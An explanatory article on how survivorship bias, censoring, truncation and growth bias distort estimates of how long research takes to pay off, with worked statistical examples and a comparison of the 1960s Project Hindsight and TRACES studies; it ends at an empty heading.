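# Survivorship bias and censoring in studies of how long research takes to pay off

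## How research lags are measured and where the measurement goes wrong

A research lag is the time between a chosen start date, such as the publication of a finding, and a chosen end date, such as its first use. Governments, medical funders and economists have measured research lags since the 1960s, mainly to learn whether spending on science pays for itself and how long that takes. Their estimates range from under a decade to several decades. People now cite these estimates in arguments about whether AI safety research that starts today can be ready before the systems that will need it.

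Most of these studies start from a successful innovation and trace its origins. Statisticians understand fairly well how this choice affects the measured lag, because the same problem arises when researchers estimate how long a virus takes to cause disease but see only people who are already ill. Similarly, studies of research lags see only the science that succeeded. Much of the theory comes from work on AIDS in the late 1980s, and epidemiologists revised it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

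### One invented field, seen twice

Suppose that 1,000 research lines start in the same year in one field. A research line, the unit that a lag study follows, is a finding, project or programme that may or may not lead to use. Only 50 of these lines will ever reach use, so the payoff fraction, p, which is the share of lines that reach use, is 5%. The lags of those 50 follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years. This means that their hazard, the chance that a line pays off in the next year given that it has not yet done so, stays constant at a little under 5%. The hazard for the other 950 is zero, and nobody can tell at the start which lines will pay off.

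Twenty years later, two people study the field. One uses backward tracing, which means choosing successful innovations and searching the past for the research behind them. The tracer finds about 32 lines of research that have paid off, with an average lag of 8.4 years, and reports that research in this field takes about eight years to pay off. Project Hindsight, the US Defense Department's 1960s study of its weapon systems, used this method.

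The other person listed all 1,000 research lines when the lines began. This list is a forward cohort, a set of research lines chosen by start date, regardless of outcome, and then followed. It includes the same 32 payoffs with the same dates, plus 968 lines that are still open. This person reports that 3.2% of the lines paid off within twenty years. A study of 101 promising medical findings later used this design.

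Both people have their dates right. The tracer's mistake is survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that succeeded. The sample leaves out the 18 lines that will pay off after year 20, so the average lag comes out too short. It also leaves out the 950 that will never pay off, so it doesn't show how rare success is.

The two losses correspond to the two factors in a short formula. The chance that a new line pays off within H years is

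P(payoff within H years) = p · F(H)

where F(H) is the share of lags no longer than H among the lines that do pay off. For exponential lags with a mean of 20 years, F(H) = 1 − e^(−H/20). Over five years that gives F(5) = 22%, and with p = 0.05 the chance of payoff is 1.1%. Somebody who knew the true mean lag perfectly and forgot about p would be out by a factor of twenty. Somebody who used the tracer's 8.4 years as though it were the mean of an exponential would get F(5) = 45%, and would be out by a factor of forty.

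A lag prior, an expectation about how long new research will take based on past lags, usually comes from samples of successes. With care, such a sample can inform F, the distribution of lags among lines of research that succeed. It contains no information about p, the probability that a line succeeds, because a field where 5% of lines succeed and a field where 90% do can produce identical sets of successes.

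### Censoring and truncation

Both observers in the invented field ran out of time, but their samples have different problems, which statisticians call right censoring and right truncation. Right censoring means that a line of research is in the sample but had not paid off when observation stopped, so its lag is known only to exceed the time elapsed by then. Right truncation means that a line enters the sample only if it has already paid off, so slow and failed lines are missing.

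| | Right censoring | Right truncation |
|---|---|---|
| What puts a line in the sample | Its start | Its payoff |
| A slow line, still open at year 20 | Present, with a lag of "more than 20 years" | Absent |
| A line that will never pay off | Present, and looks just like a slow line | Absent |
| The invented field at year 20 | 32 payoffs and 968 open lines | 32 payoffs |
| What the data can support | p · F(t), up to the end of observation | The shape of F, up to the longest lag the study could have seen |

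Researchers can accidentally make their data worse by dropping censored cases, which Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) point out is equivalent to truncating the data in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured the resulting error in a simulation of 1,000 cases, about 31% of them censored. The true median waiting time was 25. The estimated median was 22.06 when they dropped the censored cases and 25.09 when they kept them and used the right method.

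Left truncation, by contrast, makes lags look longer. A line enters the sample only if it has stayed open long enough to be noticed, so quick cases are missing. If an observer of the invented field hears of a line only once it has been open for ten years, 39% of the eventual payoffs have already happened, and the rest have an average lag of 30 years instead of 20. Alligon and colleagues cite a well-known example, the finding that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers. Later analysts attributed the gap to the fact that an actor has to live long enough to win, and when they allowed for this the difference was no longer significant.

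### The look-back window

A study that traces payoffs back to their origins searches only a limited distance into the past, called the look-back window. A payoff whose origin lies before this window either drops out of the sample or is wrongly traced to a later event inside the window. The second error distorts the average lag more.

Suppose the field is steady, with the same number of lines starting every year, and the tracer takes this year's innovations and searches back 20 years. With exponential lags of mean 20, the window catches 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, of the payoffs. The mean lag among those it catches, for a true mean μ and a window W, is

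μ − W / (e^(W/μ) − 1)

which for μ = W = 20 gives 20 − 11.6 = 8.4 years. Doubling the window does not cure this. A 50-year window still gives 15.5 years, and the tracer needs a window of about a century to get above 19.

Under this formula, when the window is short compared with the true lags, the measured mean is about half the window, however long those lags are. If the true mean lag were 200 years instead of 20, a 20-year window would give a measured mean of 9.8 years instead of 8.4. So if a study's average lag is slightly under half its look-back window, that average mostly reflects the window's length.

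### Growth bias

In a growing field, where more research lines start each year than the year before, backward tracing underestimates the mean lag, even with unlimited records and perfect memory. This error is called growth bias.

An innovation that appears today with a lag of t years began t years ago. If the number of starts grows continuously at rate r, there were only e^(−rt) times as many starts t years ago as there are now. So the lags behind today's innovations follow f(t) · e^(−rt), rescaled to add up to one, where f(t) is the true distribution of lags among lines of research that pay off. Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases*, derive this result for epidemics, where the lag runs from infection to, say, the first symptom. They compare it to a growing population, which contains more young people than its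 death rates alone would produce.

If lags are exponentially distributed and research starts grow exponentially, the backward-traced rate is the lag rate plus the growth rate, because multiplying two exponentials adds their rates. A mean lag of 20 years is a rate of 0.05 a year. If starts grow 5% a year, which doubles them about every 14 years, the backward-traced rate is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, and the measured mean falls to 10 years. With 2% growth, it is about 14 years. If starts shrink by 2% a year, the bias reverses and the measured mean is about 33 years.

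A growing field can also make a short window look better than it is. With 5% growth and a 20-year window, the measured mean drops to 6.9 years, yet the window catches 86% of today's payoffs instead of 63%. A tracer who checked how many innovations had origins too old to find would be wrongly reassured, because growth lowers that share while also pushing the measured mean further down.

Growth bias also affects measurements of citation age within science. Yin and Wang (2017), in *The Time Dimension of Science*, compared two ways of measuring it for papers published in a given year: looking backward at the ages of their references, and looking forward at when later papers cite them. Earlier researchers had used both and disagreed about the shape of the distribution. Of the seventeen studies that gave a formula for the backward-looking ages, twelve favoured an exponential or a variant of it,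 while the forward-looking ages spread out much more. Using the Web of Science, a large citation database, Yin and Wang found the same underlying curve in both once they allowed for growth. The backward version has an extra factor, e^(−βt), where β is the growth rate of publications, and this factor dominates over long spans. They could then convert one kind of measurement into the other, and the results matched real data very closely. However, the conversion requires the number of citations made in each year, and a set of traced innovations lacks that kind of information.

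Two cautions from the epidemic literature also apply to research lags. Park and colleagues show that, in steady exponential growth, growth bias and right truncation are the same distortion, because pooling every line that has both started and finished by today yields the same f(t) · e^(−rt). An analyst who corrects for both will therefore overcorrect. Charniga and colleagues advise organising the data forwards from the first event where possible and correcting for truncation only. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, correcting for truncation raised the estimated mean incubation period from 3.49 to 4.69 days and the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 to 14 days.

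### What the AIDS data could and could not reveal

A close parallel to backward-traced research is the study of the incubation period of AIDS, the time from infection with HIV to diagnosis. In the mid-1980s the infection date was unknown for most patients, but people who had caught the virus from a blood transfusion could often date it. American investigators collected these cases after the patients had fallen ill. *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival-data, with application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) describes the problem with these data: nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected, and the data covered only those who had developed AIDS within a certain period. This is like having the start dates of research projects that paid off without knowing how many projects were started.

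Lagakos and colleagues solved this by running time backwards. The analyst starts with patients who were infected at least three years before the data closed and fell ill within three years. All of them had the chance to be in the sample, so the share who took a full three years, rather than one or two, is a fair estimate. The analyst repeats the calculation for each length of lag and multiplies the results together. This gives F(t), the share of lags no longer than t, divided by F at the longest lag the study could have observed. The analyst can learn, for example, that half of the lags under three and a half years were under two, but not what share of all lags were under three and a half years. They therefore call the part they can estimate the "identifiable aspects".

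Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment*, reached the same limit with a different model, in which infections arrive at random at a changing rate. They found that the total number infected and the percentiles of the incubation period were hard to identify, because very different values fit the data equally well. *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) gives the general condition that lags are right truncated if individuals come under observation at the second event and the analyst then dates the first. Every backward-tracing study of research collects its lags this way.

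The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for data of this kind, analyzes patients infected from January 1983 onward. The data closed on 30 June 1986, so the longest incubation that could be observed was 3.5 years. The analyst has to assume what share of incubations, if any, last longer, because the data cannot show it. As the assumed share rises from none to 55%, the estimated effect of age on the hazard, from the same data, rises from a factor of 3.2 to 7.7.

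Published estimates of the AIDS incubation period therefore varied widely. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, reported a mean of 8.23 years for adults and noted that other researchers had arrived at 4.5 and 15. The gay community of San Francisco had unusually good records of when infections occurred. *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989), published in *Nature*, used them to work out which incubation period would produce the known diagnoses from the known infections. It gave a median of 9.8 years, with less uncertainty than earlier estimates. The improvement came from counting infections independently of diagnoses. A historian of research lags likewise needs a count of projects started that is independent of the sample of projects that paid off.

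### Using the lines that are still open

A forward cohort supplies that count, but it comes with censored cases, and these need careful handling. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which draws a curve of the share of lines still open after each length of time. Write S(t) for that share. At every date when a payoff occurs, the estimator divides the number of payoffs by the number of lines then at risk, meaning lines still open and still under observation, and multiplies the curve by one minus that fraction:

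S(t) = product, over all payoff times up to t, of (1 − payoffs ÷ lines at risk)

In an invented example, a study follows ten lines of research. Three pay off, in years 4, 9 and 15. The other seven have not paid off when the study closes. Two of them started late and have been open for only 6 and 12 years, and the other five for between 20 and 30 years.

1. In year 4 all ten lines are at risk and one pays off, so the curve drops from 1 to 0.90.
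2. By year 9 the line that paid off has gone, and so has the line censored at year 6. Eight remain, one pays off, and the curve drops to 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.79.
3. By year 15 six lines remain. One pays off, and the curve drops to 0.79 × 5/6 = 0.66.
4. Nothing happens after that, and the curve runs flat at 0.66 until the last line leaves observation.

The line censored at year 6 was included when calculating the size of the drop in year 4, but it counted only for the six years it was observed. The estimate is that 34% of lines pay off by year 15. A crude count would give 3 out of 10, which treats the late starters as if they had been observed for the full period. Dropping the seven open lines would give 3 out of 3, with a mean lag of 9.3 years.

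The estimator assumes that a censored line of research had the same prospects as the lines that stayed under observation. That is reasonable when a line leaves the data because the study ended, but doubtful when a funder closes a programme because the work was going badly. If closure rules out payoff, it should be treated as a competing risk, an event that prevents the one of interest. Alligon and colleagues give an example from bone-marrow and stem-cell transplants, where death rules out relapse. Treating deaths as censored gave a five-year probability of relapse of 0.515, while the correct figure was 0.316. Treating abandoned research lines as unfinished would inflate the estimated payoff fraction in the same way.

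### Few successes, or slow ones

The flat stretch at the end of a Kaplan–Meier curve is the plateau, and its height is the natural estimate of the share of lines that will never pay off. Cure models put this idea into an equation. A cure model is a statistical model of waiting times in which some cases never reach the event; the name comes from cancer research, where the event is relapse or death and the patients who escape it count as cured. In the notation of Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*,

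S(t) = (1 − p) + p · S_u(t)

where S_u(t) is the share still waiting among the cases that will eventually have the event. Since S_u(t) is just 1 − F(t), the equation is the payoff formula turned round: 1 − S(t) = p · F(t). As t grows, S_u(t) falls to zero and the curve levels off at 1 − p. In research the meaning flips, and the "cured" lines are the ones that come to nothing.

Follow-up must be long enough to show whether a survival curve levels off. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate this with 261 patients in a leukaemia trial. Over the full 7.3 years of follow-up, the curve flattens at about 0.33, with no events after year 4.6, and a cure model fits well. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve is still falling. They also describe an earlier review of six cancer trials, each analysed at two dates. The early cure-model estimates of mean survival sometimes differed meaningfully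 from the later ones, and the direction of the difference could not be predicted.

Cut off early, then, a forward cohort of research lines has an ambiguity of its own. Compare the invented field, in which 5% of lines ever pay off with a mean lag of 20 years, with another in which every line pays off but the mean lag is 450 years. These are the payoffs to expect from 1,000 lines in each:

| Years since the start | 5% ever pay off, mean lag 20 years | All pay off, mean lag 450 years |
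|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 22 |
| 20 | 32 | 43 |
| 40 | 43 | 85 |
| 100 | 50 | 199 |

At year 10 the two fields differ by two payoffs, but chance alone moves such counts by four or five. At year 20 a careful analyst might begin to suspect a difference, but only if the lags are exponential. If the slow field's lags can have any shape, its payoffs can match the sparse field's exactly until the study ends, whenever that is. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues call the late censored cases "observationally indistinguishable" because each could be a line that will never pay off or one that has not paid off yet.

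The original condition for sufficient follow-up, due to the statisticians Ross Maller and Xian Zhou, is that it must last longer than the longest possible wait among the cases that will have the event. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) treats that condition as both necessary and sufficient for the plateau to give the right answer. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, think it too strict to be met in practice, since a relapse after 20 years is rare but possible. They would accept a follow-up that misses, say, 1% of the eventual events. Even that relaxed standard requires 92 years for the invented field. Another rule of thumb, set out by Mudunkotuwa and colleagues, requires the share of eventual payoffs still to come to be less than 5% of the share of all lines still open. The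 invented field would pass after 61 years. Few records of research go back that far. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) treats estimating the required follow-up as a separate problem from testing whether the present one is enough.

Yuen and Musta warn in particular against judging by eye whether a curve has flattened. A curve that looks flat can lead researchers to treat the remaining cases as cured and so overestimate the cured share, which for research lines means underestimating p. Poor record-keeping can also produce a false plateau. In one transplant study of 48 patients, active monitoring ended after a year. The statistics supported a cure model when Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cut the data at one year, but not when they used the full 1.6 years. Research programmes similarly tend to report diligently while a grant runs and patchily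 afterwards.

For some purposes the ambiguity does no harm. A forward cohort watched for H years estimates the product p · F(H) directly, and a planner with a five-year horizon can use that figure without knowing p. The ambiguity matters when the planner's horizon is longer than the record, or when somebody wants to know whether an old line could still pay off. In the invented field, a line still open after 20 years has a 1.9% chance of ever paying off, down from 5% at the start, and about a 0.4% chance of doing so in the next five years. In the slow field, its chance of eventual payoff is still 100%.

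### Which dates count

The calculations so far have assumed that a line of research has a start and an end. In practice the researcher chooses both, and the choice can matter more than any of the statistics. Suppose a line had a laboratory finding in 1950, a paper proposing an application in 1962, a dedicated programme in 1970, a working prototype in 1978, first use in 1983 and routine use in 1995. The lag is 45 years from finding to routine use, but 8 years from programme to prototype. Both figures are accurate, and a reader who sees only "the lag" cannot tell which one it is.

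An earlier start date or a later end date lengthens the measured lag and also changes the payoff fraction, p. Suppose that out of 1,000 laboratory findings, 100 lead to a proposed application, 25 of those get a programme, and 10 reach first use. Then p is 1% counted from the finding, 10% from the proposal and 40% from the programme. A later start date gives shorter lags and better odds because most of the failures happened before it. So p and F have to come from the same pair of dates. Combining the lag from a study of programmes with the payoff fraction from a study of discoveries, or the reverse, gives prospects that don't describe any real line of research.

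Early start dates also make the other biases worse because they lengthen the lag being measured. With a longer lag, more payoffs fall outside a fixed look-back window, growth shortens the backward-traced average more, and a forward cohort must be followed for longer before its plateau is informative. Late end dates have the same effect, because a line of research that has reached first use but not routine use is then still censored.

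Backward tracing has another problem with start dates, which no formula can correct. The tracer picks the 1950 finding as the start because of what it led to. In 1950 it was one finding among thousands, and nobody would mark a start date for those that led nowhere. A forward cohort needs a rule that can identify a start on the day it happens, such as the award of a grant or the publication of a paper with a stated practical aim. Such a rule will usually pick a later date than a historian would, so part of the difference between backward and forward estimates for the same field comes from defining the start differently.

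## Weapons and civilian technologies traced back: Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two US government agencies traced useful technologies back to the research behind them and came to opposite conclusions. The Defense Department examined twenty weapon systems in Project Hindsight and found that recent curiosity-driven science had contributed almost nothing directly. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of that science, examined five civilian innovations in TRACES and found that curiosity-driven science accounted for about 70% of the key events. The findings differed mostly because of choices the researchers made before collecting evidence, above all which innovations to trace and how far back to go.

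The Defense Department and the NSF both had money at stake. The Defense Department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and some administrators wondered whether it could leave that work to civilian agencies. In 1966 a preview of Hindsight circulated in Washington, and the NSF objected to what it implied about basic research. The Pentagon replaced a passage that called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small" with one stressing that research had contributed most when it was directed towards a need. The NSF then commissioned TRACES from a research institute in Chicago in response to Hindsight.

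### From the missile back to the laboratory

Raymond Isenson, the Army colonel who directed Hindsight, explained its method in the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969). He worked backwards from finished systems because an engineer who has built a missile can usually say where a component came from. Scientists seldom know where their results end up, so asking them would miss most of the uses. The Department of Defense picked a range of systems, including the Minuteman and Polaris ballistic missiles, the C-141 transport aircraft, a howitzer, two sea mines and a navigation satellite. Where it could, it chose systems with a clear predecessor, because the teams were looking only for science and technology that the predecessor had not used.

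For each system, a team of military and civilian specialists read the design documents and asked the engineers who had developed it for clues to anything new. They then traced each new idea back from person to person until they reached whoever had started it. They recorded each step as an "Event", meaning a novel idea together with the first work to test whether it was feasible. A component might have one Event behind it or a long chain of them. The teams spent about three months on a system and did not look for anything earlier than 1945.

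They ended up with 710 Events. For most systems they found 100 to 150 contributions but could study only some of them in detail. The share they studied ranged from about 20% for the C-141 to over 95% for the mines. Isenson thought an exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many Events.

The teams classed 91% of the Events as technology and 9% as science. They credited 0.3%, about two Events, to undirected research, which Isenson described as research meant to expand the frontiers of knowledge. Nearly all the other science Events were directed basic research, done to solve a specific assigned problem. The median directed-research Event took nine years to appear in the design of a weapon. Some of the undirected work took twenty years or more.

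Two features of the counting matter for the lag. In practice, Isenson counted research as undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a mission, so the work of a physicist following her curiosity inside a defence programme would have counted as directed. Many Events also happened while engineers were already building the weapon. About 41% of the Events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind Minuteman II, came after development had started. Development of Lance had begun on the mistaken assurance that the necessary knowledge was in hand. Work of this kind has a customer waiting for it, so its lag is bound to be short, and that lag is weak evidence of how long research takes to pay off when nobody has yet asked for the result.

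### The torpedo that two teams studied

Isenson worried that a different team might have found different Events, so he had two teams study the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One team investigated almost 40% more Events than the other, and its sample included about 90% of the other team's. The teams agreed closely on who had paid for the work, who had done it and what it cost. He also noted that these proportions had barely changed as the project grew from 100 Events to 710. In his view, this answered the worry about repeatability.

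His numbers also imply something he did not point out, that the two teams tended to find the same Events and miss the same ones. He estimated that the larger sample held less than 70% of the torpedo's possible Events. If the other team had drawn its Events at random from all the possible ones, less than 70% of them should have appeared in the larger sample, but about 90% did. Both teams presumably found the Events with good records and willing witnesses. Missing the same Events would make the two samples agree closely even though both were incomplete.

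Members of the Minuteman II team reported that companies were happy to supply documents showing their contributions, because they hoped for more contracts. Government laboratories had often changed staff and lacked the records, time or motive to do the same. Isenson thought the individual teams' biases partly balanced out. But older work is the most likely to be missed when records and people disappear, which would shorten the measured lags whichever laboratory had done the work.

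### What the nine years can mean

The nine-year median comes from roughly sixty Events, and the 1945 cut-off limited how large it could be. The limit varied by system because the weapons were completed in different years.

| System | Milestone | Years after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullpup A air-to-surface missile | First production run, 1958 | 13 |
| Hound Dog air-to-surface missile | Development essentially complete, 1959 | 14 |
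| Polaris A-1 submarine missile | Introduction to the fleet, 1960 | 15 |
| FADAC artillery computer | Army standard equipment, 1961 | 16 |
| M-102 howitzer | Early models available, 1962 | 17 |
| Mark 46 Mod 0 torpedo | First deliveries to the fleet, 1963 | 18 |

Hindsight measured each lag up to the point when engineers built the new knowledge into the design. That point came before these milestones, so the longest lags it could record were even shorter. Development of Bullpup began in 1954, so an idea in its first design could have a recorded lag of at most nine years. If the true lags ran to several decades, windows this short would produce a median of about half their length, here six to ten years. A measured median of nine years is therefore compatible with a true median of either nine or forty years.

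One bias, by contrast, could make the recorded lags too long. The teams measured the time until an Event was used in the system they were studying, but over 80% of the Events were used in more than one weapon. Where an earlier weapon had already used the idea, the lag to first use was shorter than the one Hindsight recorded. Nobody has worked out how often this happened.

Isenson also measured a much earlier stage, the wait between having an idea and starting work on it. The median was a few days and the mean three to four weeks. He suspected that research does not survive long delays, and that originators turn to something else if they cannot get money quickly. If he was right, the measured waits are short partly because the ideas that waited longest never became Events and so were left out of the sample.

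### Successes without a comparison

Isenson acknowledged in the final report that his teams had studied only successes, and that nobody could conclude from them that a given style of management would ensure success. But he then argued that the other styles must have been less effective because they had not shown as high a rate of use. This doesn't follow, because calculating a rate of use requires the number of projects run in each style, including those that produced nothing, and Hindsight did not have those numbers.

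For one comparison he did have a denominator. He compared the shares of Events that came from universities, industry and the Department's own laboratories with the shares of applied research money that each received. The shares agreed to within a few percentage points, and he concluded that no type of organization was more efficient than the others. Without the budget figures, a reader could easily have assumed that the type with the most Events was the most efficient.

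The teams also found at least four cases in which the researcher behind a successful technology had split from colleagues who thought little of the approach, moved elsewhere and found new funding. Isenson concluded that every field needs several independent sources of funds. That may well be good advice, but because the teams traced research back from successful technologies, they missed the researchers who made the same break and turned out to be wrong.

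He anticipated the objection that he should have had a control group, and replied that failures are extremely hard to define. His example was the Navaho, a long-range cruise missile that the Air Force cancelled in 1957 before it became operational. He still called it "a most prolific source of useful technology", and concluded that studying unsuccessful weapons would reveal nothing about poor research management. He also argued that disproving a hypothesis can be as important as proving one, so perhaps only inconclusive research should count as failure. He wrote that distinguishing inconclusive research from merely incomplete research was a delicate problem well beyond his teams.

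Whether the Navaho succeeded depends on the unit one follows. It failed as a missile, but the separate lines of research within it, such as the work on its engines, may have done very well. This is a reason to follow Events instead of weapons, as Hindsight already did for the weapons that succeeded. The teams could have drawn a hundred ideas at random from the Department's project files for 1950, including the Navaho's, and checked how many were in an operational system by 1967. They had a workable test of whether an idea was in use by that date.

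If Project Hindsight had followed a list of 1950 ideas forward, it also would not have needed to separate inconclusive research from incomplete research, because a forward cohort records both as still open. Isenson could then have reported the share of those ideas that reached a weapon within seventeen years, which would have been more useful to the people setting his budget than the median lag among the ideas that did.

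He fully conceded that Hindsight could support no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research, because the important work lay outside the years it covered. Anyone who counted how often the engineers had used Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law would get a total far larger than 710. He also noted that people doing undirected research had trained the scientists and engineers who produced the Events, and that Hindsight had no way to count this.

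### Five innovations traced without a limit

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) took up the question that Isenson had set aside. It covers five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a technique for studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). For each one, researchers drew a "tracing", a chart of the key events that led to it, with no limit on how far back it could go. Some events date from the 1850s.

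They sorted the events into three kinds. Non-mission research is the search for knowledge without special regard for its application. Mission-oriented research is work done for a specific application before anyone has a prototype. The third kind is development and application, which covers prototypes and engineering design. About 70% of the events were non-mission, and in all five cases non-mission research supplied the origins. It also came early:

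| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events already done | Mission-oriented events already done |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

A tracer who stopped twenty years before the innovation would have missed 70% of the non-mission events, so Hindsight could hardly have found them. This seems at first to explain the whole disagreement, but the same table can be used to check how much of it the window accounts for.

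Out of 100 TRACES events, 70 are non-mission and 30 belong to the other two kinds. A twenty-year window would remove 70% of the non-mission events, leaving 21. If the other 30 were all mission-oriented, the window would remove 38% of them, leaving about 19. If they were all late development work, it might remove none. The non-mission share would therefore fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%. This is a large drop, but the share would still be far above Hindsight's 0.3%, and above the 9% that Hindsight attributed to science of every kind.

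The choice of innovations must account for some of the remaining gap. The NSF picked technologies that were new to the world, while the Defense Department picked improved versions of weapons it already had and left out any science or technology that the older versions had used. The launching system of Polaris, for example, came mainly from torpedo technology that predated 1945, so the teams had little there to record as new. Neither sample represents technology in general. Most technical change is incremental, so the NSF's five famous breakthroughs are unusual, and missiles that replace other missiles are unusual in a different way.

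Classification probably accounts for more of the disagreement between the two studies. Hindsight's teams had to classify work on a new material, or the first demonstration of a new concept, as technology. TRACES teams sorted their events independently, without detailed rules, and could call the same work non-mission research if nobody had had a specific application in mind. Hindsight's definition of an Event also included a test of feasibility, which suited engineering better than theorems.

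### The problem of the first ancestor

Without a time limit, the lag depends on where the historian stops or the archive runs out, because every discovery builds on earlier ones. The tracing for magnetic ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and runs through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s, a lag of more than fifty years. But the crystal chemists of 1895 had also learned from earlier work, and the theory of magnetism rests on Maxwell's work, which rests on Faraday's. A historian could start the count at any of these points and defend the choice.

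Suppose that every event draws on two earlier ones, and that each step back covers eight years. A tracer who goes three steps back from an innovation finds 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 events, with an average age of 19 years. One who goes six steps back finds 126 events, with an average age of 41 years. Real events share many of their ancestors, so the count would grow more slowly, but the average age would still rise with every step. The share of basic science would rise too, because the further back one goes, the less likely it is that anybody had the final product in mind.

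This differs from the problem of a short look-back window. In the invented field of 1,000 lines, every line had a single start date, so a wide enough window gave the right average. In a tracing like the one for ferrites, each wider search gives a longer lag. The average lag between a technology and its scientific origins is undefined until someone sets a rule for what counts as an origin.

The NSF's next study, a 1973 follow-up to TRACES by the Battelle laboratories, tried such a rule on more cases. It measured each innovation from first conception, when somebody had the idea for it, to first realization. This makes the lags much shorter. A table in the book chapter *How Is Science Done?* gives intervals of the same kind for eighteen innovations, including 32 years for the heart pacemaker, 25 for hybrid corn and 6 for the video tape recorder. The video tape recorder was also one of the five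 technologies in TRACES, where most of the key events lay decades before the innovation, so it has two correct histories of very different lengths.

The eighteen intervals average 19 years, with a median of 15.5, and range from about a month for medical X-ray imaging to 56 years for photography. The date of conception is also a matter of judgement. The table dates antibiotics from 1910, for a lag of 30 years, but starting from Alexander Fleming's observation of penicillin in 1928 would make the lag 12 years. It dates nuclear energy from 1919, for a lag of 26 years, but starting from the discovery of fission at the end of 1938 would cut that to under seven. The table's title describes the entries as "fruitful ideas", so the selection for success is explicit.

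### Critics and defenders

Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who had worked at the NSF, published a scathing critique of Hindsight in the first issue of *Science Studies* in 1971. His most important objection was that the method gave all Events the same weight. The transistor changed the design of nearly every later weapon, but the Event that produced it, one of the few that the teams credited to basic science, counted the same in the percentages as a minor improvement to a torpedo. Isenson had granted that Events differed in value but had no scale for measuring it.

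The objection to equal weighting is more serious for the lag than it may seem. A median over Events measures how long a typical contribution took, but a planner usually wants to know how long the decisive ones took, and these may be older and fewer. If the handful of Events that mattered most took twenty years and the many small ones took five, the median would be close to five. Kreilkamp also thought that historians and management scholars should have been more involved in the work, which is fair, though the historians of TRACES did not settle the question of origins either. He paid little attention to TRACES, where equal weighting is just as much of a problem.

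The Hindsight teams found that 61% of the Events aimed to meet a specific system requirement, and that over 85% of the technological ones came after an applications group had defined the problem. Findings like these supported the popular view that demand drives innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the empirical studies behind that view, including Hindsight, and found them inadequate. They argued that the researchers had used "demand" so loosely that it could cover almost any need, not just market demand as economists define it.

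Backward tracing makes this confusion easy. Any component in a working missile has, by definition, met some requirement, and a tracer who asks will hear about it. To learn whether requirements prompt research, one would also need to know which requirements the Department issued that nobody met, and Hindsight's teams had no reason to collect those.

The Defense Department has had supporters too. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, describes Hindsight as an attempt to settle the matter by objective analysis, and accuses the NSF of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit it in advance. The charge has some force, since TRACES was a response to Hindsight by an agency whose budget depended on the answer, it rested on five innovations, and its teams classified events by their own judgment. But the Pentagon was defending a budget as well, and Isenson started from questions that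 challenged its research spending. Hindsight had the better procedure, with written definitions, a larger sample and a repeated torpedo study, but these don't solve the problem of its 1945 cut-off.

The most careful defence of that cut-off appeared in 2019. The defenders looked at when the Events behind each system had occurred, and pointed out that the numbers fell steadily further back than about five years before development. They argued that if the window had cut off many Events, the numbers should have risen towards its edge. They concluded that twenty years was a plausible outer limit for mature systems.

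The argument would work in a steady field, but American research was growing fast in those years. Isenson reported that the number of scientists and engineers outside the Department's own laboratories roughly quadrupled from 1946 to 1963, which is growth of about 8% a year. If the number of new lines of research started each year grew at that rate, and their true lags averaged 20 years with the exponential shape used earlier, a tracer with perfect records would find an average lag of under eight years. Only 7% of the origins would lie more than twenty years back, although 37% of the true lags are longer than that. The counts would decline towards the early edge of the window, as they do in Hindsight, and fading memories and missing files would make the decline steeper. So the decline in the number of Events is weak evidence that the window was long enough. In TRACES, 38% of the mission-oriented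 events, the kind closest to most of what Hindsight counted, were over twenty years old.

The same defenders have a better argument about scope. They suggest that basic science matters much more in creating a technology than in improving it, so TRACES, which studied new civilian products, and Hindsight, which studied upgraded weapons, could both be right. They imagine repeating Hindsight with a fifty-year window. In 1967, the window would have reached back to early work on engines and aircraft and included plenty of science. In 2014, they predict, the study would find what Hindsight found, because the basic systems already existed when the window began. Testing this prediction would not be very expensive, since Hindsight took about 40 person-years, or roughly $6 million at 2019 prices. As of 2019, nobody had repeated it.

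The project's leaders, Isenson and Chalmers Sherwin, the Pentagon official who oversaw Hindsight, had proposed an easier remedy in *Science* in 1967. They suggested that researchers could apply the method in a series of steps, each comparing a system with its predecessor, and add up the contributions. Sherwin and Isenson thought a single large step, such as comparing a military radio of 1966 with one of 1916, would be much harder because almost everything about the two radios was different. Adding up short steps would recover the older science that each comparison leaves out. It would also show when each piece had entered the line of weapons, which would have given better dates than either study managed.

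### What a longer window leaves out

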